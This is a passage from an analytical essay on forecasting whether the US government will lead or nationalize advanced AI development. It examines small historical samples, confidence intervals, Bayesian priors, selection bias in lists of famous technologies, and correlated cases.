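Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the question is very hard and that discussion can't easily resolve it. Another possible explanation is that the workshop's participants anchored on their original guesses, because they committed to a number before seeing the base rates. Forecasters who take the outside view usually start from the base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. A second group that saw the data first would have shown how much the order mattered.

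### Why the two datasets disagree

The average rate for the three categories that appear in both datasets is 53% in the workshop's data and 28% in the earlier analysis. The workshop's exclusions can be used to test how much of this gap comes from geography.

The workshop left out 14 different items from those categories that date from about 1886 or later, when the 28% analysis begins. CRISPR was never in the earlier dataset, which leaves up to 13 cases to remove from it. If all 13 were there and each scored 0 for US government control, removing them changes the rate to

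7.7 / (27.5 − 13) = 7.7 / 14.5 ≈ 53%

This matches the workshop's average, so geography could account for the whole gap. The match is partly luck, because both assumptions are generous, but geography would still explain most of the gap under less generous ones. If only ten of the items were in the earlier dataset, the rate would rise to 44%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If all 13 were in it but had a combined score of 1, the rate would rise to 46%.

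The two rates are linked by a simple identity, as long as the US government rarely controls innovations made abroad:

P(US government control) = P(developed in the US) × P(US government control, if developed in the US)

With 13 cases removed, 14.5 of the 27.5 innovations (53%) are American. The government controlled 53% of those, or about 28% of all 27.5 innovations (0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.28). The two 53% figures are equal by coincidence. A forecaster could accept both the 28% and the 53% rates of government control, since the first is a share of all the innovations and the second is a share of only the American ones.

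The same identity applies when comparing forecasts. The workshop's 34% is conditional on the first system to speed up AI research tenfold being American. Leaving aside the 2035 deadline, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of that should put the overall chance of a USG-led project at 0.8 × 34% ≈ 27%. The 28% average from the workshop's professional forecasters doesn't confirm the earlier base rate of 28%, because it is also conditional on American development. The rate among American innovations is more relevant for predicting what Washington will do about American AI companies.

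The choice of cases can make a dispute about coding irrelevant, as the Human Genome Project shows. A critic of the 28% analysis proposed counting the project as government-controlled, which would raise that rate to about 32%. This change would not affect the workshop's data, because the organizers had removed the project, which was international.

Differences in coding rules could still affect the rate for the remaining cases. The computer scored only 0.33 in the 28% analysis, but it could count as fully USG-led under the workshop's test because the army commissioned and acquired ENIAC. Changing its score to 1 raises the rate from 53% to 58% for the 14.5 American cases, but only from 28% to 30% for all 27.5 cases. Other scores could fall. If a government made most of the decisions about a technology but never acquired it, the technology would pass the earlier test but fail the workshop's.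 The net effect of the coding rules is therefore uncertain, but it would take several changes in the same direction to match the effect of removing foreign cases.

The workshop's two extra classes had little effect on the average, because the high rate for megaprojects and the low rate for past AI nearly cancel out. The table shows one way to get from the lower figure to the higher one.

| Calculation | Rate |
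|---|---|
| All 27.5 innovations in the earlier analysis | 28% |
| The same cases without up to 13 from outside the US | Up to 53% |
| Workshop average for the three shared categories | 53% |
| Workshop average for all five classes | 52% |
| Regression tool with equal weights | 59% |

The last increase, from 52% to 59%, comes from the statistical method rather than new historical evidence. A forecaster who thinks past AI developments are the best guide could reasonably start from 23% instead, while one who sees AI mainly as a megaproject could start from 78%.

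## How much can a few dozen cases establish?

The 28% rate of US government control comes from only 27.5 innovations, so chance could have shifted it considerably. Statisticians treat such cases like tosses of a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. A forecaster wants to know the underlying rate of government control because it would also apply to advanced AI.

The simplest methods also assume that the cases are independent, but many of these technologies came out of the same wars and agencies. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the figures below show.

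### An interval around 28%

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the underlying rate in 95% of repeated samples. Most textbooks teach the formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. For 7.7 cases out of 27.5, the interval is 11% to 45%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula is unreliable. With 40 cases and an underlying rate of 50%, for example, its "95%" intervals contain the right answer only about 92% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either of two alternatives. The easier one to calculate is the Wilson interval:

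(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n)

Here x is the number of cases in which the outcome occurred, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first part gives the centre, which is (7.7 + 1.92) / (27.5 + 3.84) ≈ 31%. The second part is about 16 percentage points, so the interval runs from 15% to 47%. The centre is above the observed rate of 28% because the formula pulls the rate towards 50%, which has the same effect as adding about four cases, half of them with the outcome. The result is approximate because the formula was designed for whole numbers and some of the innovations have fractional scores.

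Adding cases would narrow the interval only slowly. With 110 innovations and the same 28% rate, it would still run from 20% to 37%, and history may not contain 110 innovations that resemble advanced AI. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Mistakes in choosing or coding the cases add further uncertainty.

### Are the gaps for war and cost real?

To judge the gap between the wartime (35%) and peacetime (19%) rates in the 28% analysis, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference. Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, recommend adding one yes and one no to each group before using the textbook formula. In their tests with ten cases in each group, the unadjusted formula's intervals contained the true difference less than 93% of the time for 88% of the underlying rates they tried. With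 the adjustment, this happened for only 1% of the rates.

For war and peace, the adjusted rates are 6.37/17.5 ≈ 36% and 3.33/14 ≈ 24%. The interval for the difference is

0.126 ± 1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636/17.5 + 0.238 × 0.762/14) ≈ 0.126 ± 0.317

or −19 to +44 percentage points. Government control could be far more common in wartime, or somewhat less common. The same method gives −22 to +49 points for the gap between high-cost projects (3 of 8) and cheaper ones (4.7 of 19.5).

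Both intervals include zero. If war made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one nearly 40% of the time. For cost, the figure is nearly 50%. If the wartime and peacetime rates stayed the same, a researcher would need about 70 innovations in each group for the war interval to exclude zero, which is five times the current sample in total.

War and cost may still matter, because the intervals also include gaps of more than 40 points, and there are good reasons apart from these counts to expect both to have an effect. But a forecaster who raises the base rate from 28% to 35% because of a cold war with China is relying mainly on those other reasons. The forecaster should describe the adjustment as a judgement, since the counts would support one half or twice as large about equally well.

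### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods make such judgements explicit. The forecaster starts with a prior, which describes what they believed about the rate before seeing the cases, and then updates it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, it carries as much information as having already seen a yeses in a + b cases. After x yeses in n new cases, the probability that the next case is a yes is

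(a + x) / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any cases are counted, and the formula becomes (x + 1) / (n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. With x = 7.7 and n = 27.5, it gives 8.7/29.5 ≈ 29%.

The table compares this uniform prior with two others. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for someone who claims to know little, and it has only as much weight as one observed case. The sceptical prior, Beta(1, 9), is an invented example for someone who expects a rate of about 10% and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed cases.

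| Prior | Next case, after 7.7 of 27.5 | Next case, after 0 of 10 | 95% upper limit on the rate, after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 29% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 29% | 4.5% | 17% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 23% | 5.0% | 15% |

With 27.5 cases, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give almost the same estimate, and the sceptic's is only six points lower. The Jeffreys prior gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 46%, close to Wilson's. When the event has never occurred, the estimates from these two supposedly neutral priors differ by a factor of almost two. Winkler and colleagues therefore argue that neither prior is neutral in such cases. Both give even odds that the underlying rate is above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a rare event. They recommend a prior that reflects what the forecaster knows.

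### When nothing has happened yet

Takeovers are rare enough for this to matter. In none of the ten example technologies did an established private industry pass permanently into state ownership. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the ten were a fair sample. If the underlying rate is p, the chance of seeing no takeovers in ten cases is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

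p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Even if none of ten technologies was taken over, the true rate of takeover could still be one in four. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the same calculation to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because nobody in a small series has died. For more than 30 cases, the paper gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of cases.

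The workshop's historical data contained 35 American innovations, none of them coded as nationalized partway through. The exact 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 8%, so the participants' average forecast of 4% for that outcome is consistent with the record. A forecast of 0.1% would be consistent too, because a record with no events can't rule out a low rate. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would require about 300 cases with no nationalizations.

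The upper bound is also a poor forecast. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a trial programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no known false positives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average of their updated beliefs put it at 5.3%. The rule of three gave the lower figure because it assumed a higher rate of false positives, which had seemed cautious but made the illness look less likely.

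Forecasts of nationalization can go wrong in the same way. An estimate of 26% may be cautious for someone preparing for state control, but it could lead someone else to neglect rules for private companies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that estimates become even more pessimistic when an analyst combines several upper bounds. A forecaster who multiplies an upper bound on the chance of a national emergency by an upper bound on the chance of a takeover during that emergency will get a figure well above what the two records support.

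### Close matches or more cases?

A forecaster can reduce the uncertainty by admitting more cases, but the extra ones will usually resemble AI less. Suppose the right rate for AI is 40%, and a narrow class of five close matches has that underlying rate. With so few cases, the observed rate will typically miss by about 22 points. A broad class of 30 looser matches has an underlying rate of 28%, which is wrong by 12 points, but chance typically shifts its observed rate by only about 8. The two errors combine as √(12² + 8²) ≈ 14 points, so the broad class gives the better estimate despite its bias. It would lose this advantage if its underlying rate were wrong by more than about 20 points.

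In practice nobody knows the size of the bias. Partial pooling is a compromise that keeps the classes separate but pulls each one's rate towards the overall rate, with the smallest classes moving furthest:

Pooled rate = (x + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

This is the beta prior again, with the overall rate as the starting belief and m as the number of cases that belief counts for. A hierarchical model estimates m from how much the classes' rates differ beyond what chance would produce. If they differ a lot, m is small and each class's estimate stays close to its own rate.

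The table applies this to the workshop's five classes, using the smallest whole-number counts that fit the published percentages. The classes have 21 yeses in 42 entries, or 50%, and m is about 8 by a simple estimate. For past AI developments, the pooled rate is (3 + 8 × 0.5) / (13 + 8) ≈ 33%.

| Class | Observed | 95% Wilson interval | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12–77% | 46% |
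| Ambitious technologies | 5 of 8 (63%) | 31–86% | 56% |
| Dual-use technologies | 4 of 7 (57%) | 25–84% | 53% |
| Megaprojects | 7 of 9 (78%) | 45–94% | 65% |
| Past AI developments | 3 of 13 (23%) | 8–50% | 33% |

Pooling narrows the range from 23–78% to 33–65%. Someone who considers past AI the closest match should therefore start with a probability closer to a third than a quarter. The same method gives 28% for both war and peace, because the gap between them is no larger than chance would typically produce.

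Five classes provide little data for estimating m, and some innovations appear in more than one class, so the pooled rates are rough. A hierarchical model also needs its own priors. In the forecasting exercise described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the organizers used a hierarchical model to check how they had combined the participants' forecasts. Its flat prior pulled the results towards 50% because there were only 11 participants.

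### The danger of trying many splits

A researcher with a few dozen cases can split them by war, cost, decade, military use, type of inventor and many other features. Even if none of these features matters, ten independent splits have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of producing at least one 95% interval that excludes zero. If the researcher reports only that split, readers can't tell that the researcher tried nine others without finding an effect.

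Chance could explain much of the largest gap between the workshop's five classes, even though the interval for that gap excludes zero. The rate for megaprojects is 55 percentage points above the rate for past AI, and Agresti and Caffo's method gives an interval of 12 to 81 points. But the interval doesn't account for this pair having the largest gap of the ten possible pairs. Even if all five classes had the same underlying rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 40 points.

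A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, each interval must have 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, and the interval for the gap between megaprojects and past AI then runs from −3 to +96 points, which includes zero. A single test of all five rates also shows no significant difference. If the rates were equal, chance would produce at least this much variation about 12% of the time.

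Where a threshold is set can matter as much as the number of splits. The early Internet, at around $675 million, fell just short of the billion-dollar threshold for high-cost projects in the 28% analysis. If it scored 1 for government control, lowering the threshold to $500 million would raise the high-cost rate from 38% to 44% and cut the rate for cheaper projects from 24% to 20%. Moving this one case between groups would nearly double the gap, from 13 points to 24.

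That analysis reports all four factors it examined, including the two that showed no clear effect, so readers can see how many were tested. Choosing the splits and thresholds before coding the outcomes would be safer still.

### Which forecasts can a wide interval exclude?

Defenders of reference classes reply that even a wide interval excludes extreme forecasts. Removing up to 13 foreign cases from the 28% analysis leaves 7.7 government-controlled innovations out of 14.5, with a Wilson interval of 30% to 75%. The workshop's average forecast of 34% for a government-led project is inside that interval. Metaculus's forecast of 13% for a government project, on a differently worded question, is well below it. The Metaculus forecast is also below the 21% to 88% interval from the workshop's regression tool.

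But the 13% forecast is inside the 8% to 50% interval for past AI developments, so a forecaster who thinks that class is the best guide has no reason to give up the forecast. The lowest limit across the workshop's five classes is 8% and the highest is 94%, so only forecasts outside that range conflict with every class.

A forecaster may also have evidence about AI that the historical cases lack. To lower the probability of a government-led project from the base rate of 53% to 13%, that evidence would have to be about 7.5 times as likely under private development as under a government-led project. The huge private investment in AI might plausibly be that strong. Lowering the probability to 1% would take evidence more than 100 times as likely under private development, which is much harder to defend for a political decision several years away. The historical cases are therefore a good argument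 against near-certainty, but a few dozen of them can't settle a disagreement between 13% and 34%.

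## What happens when the famous cases are the ones that get counted?

Confidence intervals account for chance, but they assume that a technology's outcome had no effect on whether it entered the list. Researchers include the technologies they have heard of rather than drawing them at random from history, and some technologies, such as the atomic bomb, may be famous partly because a state ran them. Choosing cases because they are famous, when fame is related to the outcome, is called selection on salience.

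Suppose a country has developed 100 important technologies and the state ran 10 of them. Each state-run technology has an 80% chance of entering a researcher's list, and each private one has a 20% chance. The list will contain about 8 state-run technologies (10 × 0.8) and 18 private ones (90 × 0.2). The researcher will find that the state ran about 31% of the listed technologies (8/26), although the true rate is 10%.

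A longer list would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 technologies and the same probabilities, the list would have 260 cases and the same rate of 31%, but the 95% interval would narrow to about 25% to 37%.

The size of the error depends on a single ratio:

Odds on the list = true odds × (s ÷ q)

Here s is the chance that a state-run technology enters the list, and q is the chance that a private one does. In the example, the true odds of state control are 1 to 9 and s ÷ q is 4, so the odds on the list are 4 to 9, which means 31% of the listed technologies are state-run. A list can omit most historical cases and still give the right rate, as long as it omits the same share of each kind.

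The formula can also be used in reverse. The table shows the true rates that could have produced the observed rates of US government control, which are 28% for all innovations and 53% for American ones.

| Chance that a state-run technology is listed, compared with a private one | True rate if the list shows 28% | True rate if the list shows 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 44% | 69% |
| Equally likely | 28% | 53% |
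| Twice as likely | 16% | 36% |
| Four times as likely | 9% | 22% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for either dataset, and a researcher can't work it out from the list alone, because the list has no record of the missing cases.

### Why memory makes a poor sample

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

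Even within one document, the examples can differ from the systematic list. In its plan for critical technologies, the Department of Defense (1991) gave three examples of technological "trump cards" that had changed how people think about war: stealth aircraft, the atomic bomb and the Polaris missile system. All three came from military programmes, but the department judged that at least 15 of the 21 technologies on its list had significant commercial uses or potential.

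Political leaders also reason from memorable cases. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American forces had kept the South from falling. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but persuaded few colleagues. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to pick precedents that come to mind easily and superficially resemble the current situation, and keep using them despite evidence that they fit badly.

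A famous case can influence whether a government nationalizes AI even if it is poor evidence of how often governments nationalize strategic technologies. If officials think of the Manhattan Project whenever they discuss AI, they may be more likely to start a government project. A forecaster who allows for this influence should do so as a separate adjustment to the base rate. Otherwise the Manhattan Project may count twice, once as a past case and once as an influence on officials.

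Political scientists call it "selection on the dependent variable" when researchers choose cases by their outcomes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how this had misled researchers who studied economic growth. They had often examined Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies were all growing fast. All five governments had restrained or co-opted their labour movements, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped economies grow.

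Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample from across the developing world, it accounted for only 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes noted that this simple comparison couldn't disprove the theory that repression helps growth, since other factors might hide a real effect. But the pattern that had made the theory convincing didn't appear in the larger sample.

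The East Asian result matters most for lists of technologies because it could arise without anyone choosing those seven countries for their growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region was almost the same as choosing by growth. Similarly, if state-run technologies are more famous, choosing technologies by fame can overrepresent state-run ones.

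Such lists can also mislead people about causes. Aircraft and semiconductors were important to the armed forces, but most of their makers stayed private. Someone who studied only the atomic bomb, GPS and wartime synthetic rubber, which were also important to the armed forces, might conclude that military importance leads to state ownership. David Collier and James Mahoney warn in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should concern researchers even if they don't want to generalize beyond the cases they study.

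### Forty-three studies of one precedent

Nuclear technology is probably the most prominent precedent in writing about AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the invention of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and safety rules for power stations. Hatz found them by searching for nuclear terms, so the count can't show how much more popular this precedent is than aviation or electricity. But Hatz observes that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophic risks and international security.

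The history of nuclear technology is still one case, however many studies examine it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early attempts at international control is among the 43, acknowledge this problem. A recurring point in the reviewed studies is that private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology from early on. For forecasting nationalization, this is the most important difference, because it concerns the outcome being forecast.

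Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that most of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Strategists can borrow concepts from it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival powers hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The history also contains warnings. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once made an equally ambitious one, to give an international body control of atomic energy.

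Hatz contrasts these uses with copying nuclear policy, but they also differ from prediction. A single case doesn't have to be typical to show that something is possible or explain why a plan failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. That warning is useful to anyone drafting an AI treaty whether such plans fail 20% or 90% of the time, but a forecaster needs to know which figure is closer.

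Vermeer says he selected his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and partly because the technologies differ from one another. This is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but it would be a poor way to estimate a base rate, because the cases had to be prominent enough for people to propose copying their governance.

### A general rule from five technologies

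In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) uses well-known cases to predict what will happen to AI. Grogan argues that nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography all reached "the same destination" of government control by different routes, and that AI will follow them.

The argument includes no technology that mattered to states but escaped their control. In the formula, this makes q, the chance that a private case enters the list, zero, so the list will show a rate of 100% whatever the true rate is. Grogan limits the claim to dual-use technologies that materially change the balance of state power, which makes counterexamples hard to find because anyone can say that a technology the state left alone never mattered enough.

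Grogan also defines the outcome very broadly, as government authority over national security uses, and explicitly excludes ownership of the underlying science. Launch licences, mandatory access to telephone networks and separate classified computer networks all count. Grogan concedes that the American government lost its fight to restrict encryption, but still counts cryptography because the government had first established the principle that it must have access. It is hard to think of an outcome that wouldn't count if this defeat does.

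Grogan may still be right that governments will restrict AI, and the paper offers reasons that don't depend on counting cases. For example, armed forces are reluctant to rely on a supplier that can withdraw its service. But we can't use the five technologies to estimate how likely a government is to take over AI companies.

### What the published lists leave out

The 28% analysis omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 stealth fighter. Its author calls both omissions important and attributes them to the way the original data were collected. A critic asked why the list included the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics.

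Adding all four would barely change the rate. CRISPR came from university laboratories, and relativity and quantum mechanics came from Europe, so all three would probably score 0 for US government control. The F-35 would score 1, because the US government leads the programme. The new rate would be (7.7 + 1) / (27.5 + 4) = 8.7/31.5, which is still 28%.

This is only slightly reassuring, because the people who noticed these gaps were also relying on memory. They named a Nobel-winning technique, a famous fighter jet and two of the best-known theories in physics. Readers are much less likely to complain that a list leaves out an industrial catalyst or a method of testing welds. Asking what is missing from a list will mostly add other famous cases, and may not change the ratio between s and q.

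### Projects that only governments could afford

A rule can also select on the outcome even if it never mentions governments. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* limits its megaproject class to projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP. Suppose a country has 1,000 technology projects, 100 run by the state and 900 by private companies. If 20 of the state's projects and 5 of the private ones exceed the threshold, the class will be 80% state-run, although the state runs only 10% of all projects. The class's actual rate of 78% could have arisen this way.

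Cost is still a reasonable feature to match on, since advanced AI is very expensive. But high cost predicts government leadership mainly because few companies could raise so much money, and AI companies can. The cost threshold would be roughly $30 billion today. According to Grogan, OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, each in a single round.

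A better comparison would use equally expensive projects that private investors were able to fund, such as AT&T's telephone network. There may be too few of these to give a useful rate. Even so, someone who starts from 78% should lower the figure, because it partly reflects a shortage of private money that doesn't apply to AI.

Which projects qualify also depends on whether cost is measured per year or in total. The United States expects to spend about $16 billion a year on the F-35 over 60 years. That is about 0.06% of 2022 GDP, so the programme would miss the threshold in a typical year but easily pass it in total. Private projects that spread their costs over decades, such as telephone networks, would also be more likely to qualify if total cost were used.

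### When lists miss the state's work

Other biases make state control look rarer than it is. The clearest example is secrecy, which hid GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography from anyone who compiled a list before 1997. GCHQ is a British agency, so counting that work wouldn't raise a rate of *US* government control, but American agencies also keep work secret. The Department of Defense left classified work on signature control, the technology behind stealth aircraft, out of the spending totals in its published plan.

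Secrecy probably hides more of the recent record than of the older one, because governments have had less time to declassify recent projects. State control could therefore appear to decline over the decades even if it stayed constant. If a dataset larger than the one in the 28% analysis showed a decline, researchers would have to check whether secrecy could explain it.

Some lists favour commercial success. In 1990 the US Department of Commerce named 12 emerging technologies. According to the National Academies' *Critical Technologies Reports*, the department looked for technologies that could create large markets, raise productivity or lead to further innovations. A technology that the state keeps for its own use, such as a spy satellite, would do badly on market size. General-purpose technologies also have to spread through the economy, which usually involves private companies.

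The workshop's class of past AI developments has a similar problem because it includes only models with more than 1,000 citations. Academics and companies publish papers that others can cite, but a military laboratory may publish nothing. The filter could be one reason this class has the lowest rate of government-led projects.

We don't know which of these biases is strongest. The atomic bomb's fame and a high cost threshold make state control look more common, while secrecy and a focus on commercial success make it look rarer. Correcting for only one of these biases could make a forecast less accurate.

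### Fixing the list in advance

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by using a sampling frame, a list of possible cases that is ideally fixed before anyone looks at their outcomes. They then code every case on the list, or a random sample of them, without dropping the obscure ones. For technologies, the frame should be a dated document written before anyone could have known what would happen to them.

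The Defense Department's critical technologies plans of 1989 to 1992 are a good candidate source of cases. Congress required them in a September 1988 law, and the first edition is dated 15 March 1989 (Department of Defense, 1989). It named 22 technologies, which Air Force Magazine (1989) printed, while the 1990 edition named 20 and the 1991 edition 21. The list changed little from year to year, so a researcher should use only one edition to avoid counting the same technologies several times.

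The 1991 list suits this purpose because it includes many technologies that nobody would think of as precedents for AI. It covers semiconductors, software and biotechnology, but also data fusion, composite materials and computational fluid dynamics. It also includes "machine intelligence and robotics", which a researcher would have to remove because AI is the case being forecast. The officials chose technologies that the American military already wanted, and AI resembles them in that important way.

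According to the National Academies, the plans left out nuclear technologies. This omits the most famous case of state control, which would be a serious gap in a study of who builds powerful technologies first. It matters less for a count of takeovers, which would not include nuclear weapons anyway.

Choosing the cases would still take some work. The National Academies' *Comparison of Technology Lists* warns that there is no standard way to classify technologies, and that many of the department's 21 headings are very broad. Each heading contains narrower "component fields". Semiconductors have nine, including high-resolution lithography, and machine intelligence has seven, including speech processing and machine learning. The first five headings have 29 fields between them, so the whole list might yield about 120 cases if the other headings have similar numbers of fields. A researcher should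 decide whether to count headings or fields as cases before coding anything.

To count takeovers, the researcher would record whether private American companies owned each technology in May 1991, then check each later year for a transfer to the state. Excluding machine intelligence, the list has at least 14 technologies with commercial uses. If all 14 were in private hands for the 35 years to 2026, that would give 490 technology-years. If the researcher found no takeovers in that time, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate would be about 3/490, or 0.6%, which implies a chance of at most 6% over ten years.

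The coders would first have to settle hard cases, such as whether the government's minority stake in Intel counts as nationalization. They would also need company records to find out who controlled and funded each technology. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (1992), a report by congressional auditors, found that the Defense Department's method for tracking spending on critical technologies didn't collect data on contractors' own research.

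The plan's dated goals could also help determine who builds a technology first. The Department of Defense expected computers capable of a trillion operations per second by 1996. Intel built the first one, ASCI Red, under contract for a government laboratory, and it reached that speed in December 1996. The government commissioned and acquired the machine, so it would probably count as a government-led project under the workshop's test.

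Another goal was to demonstrate AI for autonomous weapons and vehicles by 2005. In October of that year, a Stanford University team's driverless car won a 212 km desert race organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA put up the $2 million prize but did not direct the team's work or acquire the car, so a coder would probably record this success as not government-led. Using the plan's goals would settle in advance which moment to judge. But the department intended to achieve many of them itself, so using them would probably overstate how often the government leads.

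Technologies that failed should stay in the dataset. Waldner and Smith warn in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even a complete list of existing countries can mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived. Technologies can disappear in the same way. If a government keeps funding weak projects that a company would abandon, a list of the survivors will overstate the state's share. An old list avoids this only if the researcher also codes the technologies that failed.

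Even an old list leaves some room for bias, because today's researchers already know roughly how its technologies turned out and could pick the list that suits their argument. The National Academies call the choices behind all such lists "inherently subjective and uncertain". A researcher could apply the same codebook to the Defense Department's military list and the Commerce Department's commercial one, and publish both rates. The gap between them would show readers how much the result depends on who wrote the list.

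## What happens when several cases share the same history?

Even a list that a researcher fixes in advance can contain fewer independent cases than entries. During the Second World War, the US government built nuclear plants, paid for synthetic rubber factories, directed aircraft production and commissioned the ENIAC computer. All four followed from the same mobilization for war, and most of them might have turned out differently without it, so they provide less evidence about how states treat strategic technologies than four independent cases would.

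### How cases overlap

The simplest overlap is one technology listed under two names. A list could include both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, although the Manhattan Project built the first reactors as well as the first bombs. It could also include both the internet and ARPANET, the earlier network that the Pentagon's research agency funded. The 28% analysis counts them as one case. If that case scored 1 for government control, splitting it in two would raise the rate from 28% to 31%.

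Different technologies can also owe their outcomes to the same war, agency or statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered reactors, their fuel and patents on atomic weapons. Coding each of these as a separate case would count one act of Congress three times.

Finally, one innovation can belong to several reference classes. The workshop's five classes have about 42 entries for 35 innovations. Suppose the atomic bomb appears in three of them, as an ambitious technology, a dual-use technology and a megaproject. Recoding it as private would lower the rate for each of those three classes by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the plain average of all five classes by nearly 8 points. If each innovation were listed only once, the same change would lower the overall rate by only 3 points.

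Removing duplicate entries fixes repeated names and classes. It doesn't help when cases share a war or statute, because the technologies are different and the government could have treated them differently.

### States that copy one another

Cases from other countries may add less new evidence than they seem to. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently. *Parasites and politics* reports that Galton described customs from a common source as duplicate copies of the original. Researchers now call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

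Governments copy ownership choices too. Bolivia founded a national oil company in 1936. When Brazil's government set up a national oil body about two years later, its energy commission cited the Bolivian and Argentine companies as examples to follow. Mahdavi found that governments of oil-producing countries were more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so. The effect was stronger within regions and had largely faded after two years.

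One country's experience can also discourage others from nationalizing. Kobrin (1985) argues in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* that the takeovers in Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951 inhibited further ones, because oil companies punished both countries by cutting them off from international markets. The North African takeovers of 1971 showed that such sanctions no longer worked, which encouraged other governments to nationalize. Countries that left their oil industries in private hands in the 1950s were therefore not making independent decisions either.

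The same applies to privatization. *The Worldwide Diffusion of Market-Oriented Infrastructure Reform, 1977–1999* argues that coercion from abroad and imitation of other countries strongly influenced reforms of infrastructure industries, including the sale of state-owned firms. A long list of countries with private telephone companies may therefore partly reflect a policy that spread from a few of them.

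Ignoring these links can make a researcher see causes that aren't there. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which nearby nations resembled one another but the two variables did not affect each other. Ordinary regressions should have found a false relationship about 5% of the time, but they found one up to 77% of the time when the resemblance was strong. The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations between national characteristics, controlling for geography and shared ancestry, and found that half were compatible with no association.

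### How many independent cases are there?

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a larger set of related ones:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each cluster of related cases, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike outcomes within a cluster are. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* (Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of students in seminar groups, whose exam results tend to be similar because they share a teacher. If ρ is 0, the group makes no difference and each student counts as a separate case. If ρ is 1, everyone in a group gets the same grade, so each group provides only as much information as one student.

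Suppose the 27.5 innovations in the 28% analysis form clusters of about four, with a correlation of 0.4. At a rate of 28%, this means that if the government controlled one technology in a cluster, the chance that it controlled any other is 57%. If it did not control the first, the chance is 17%. The effective sample size is

27.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 27.5 / 2.2 = 12.5

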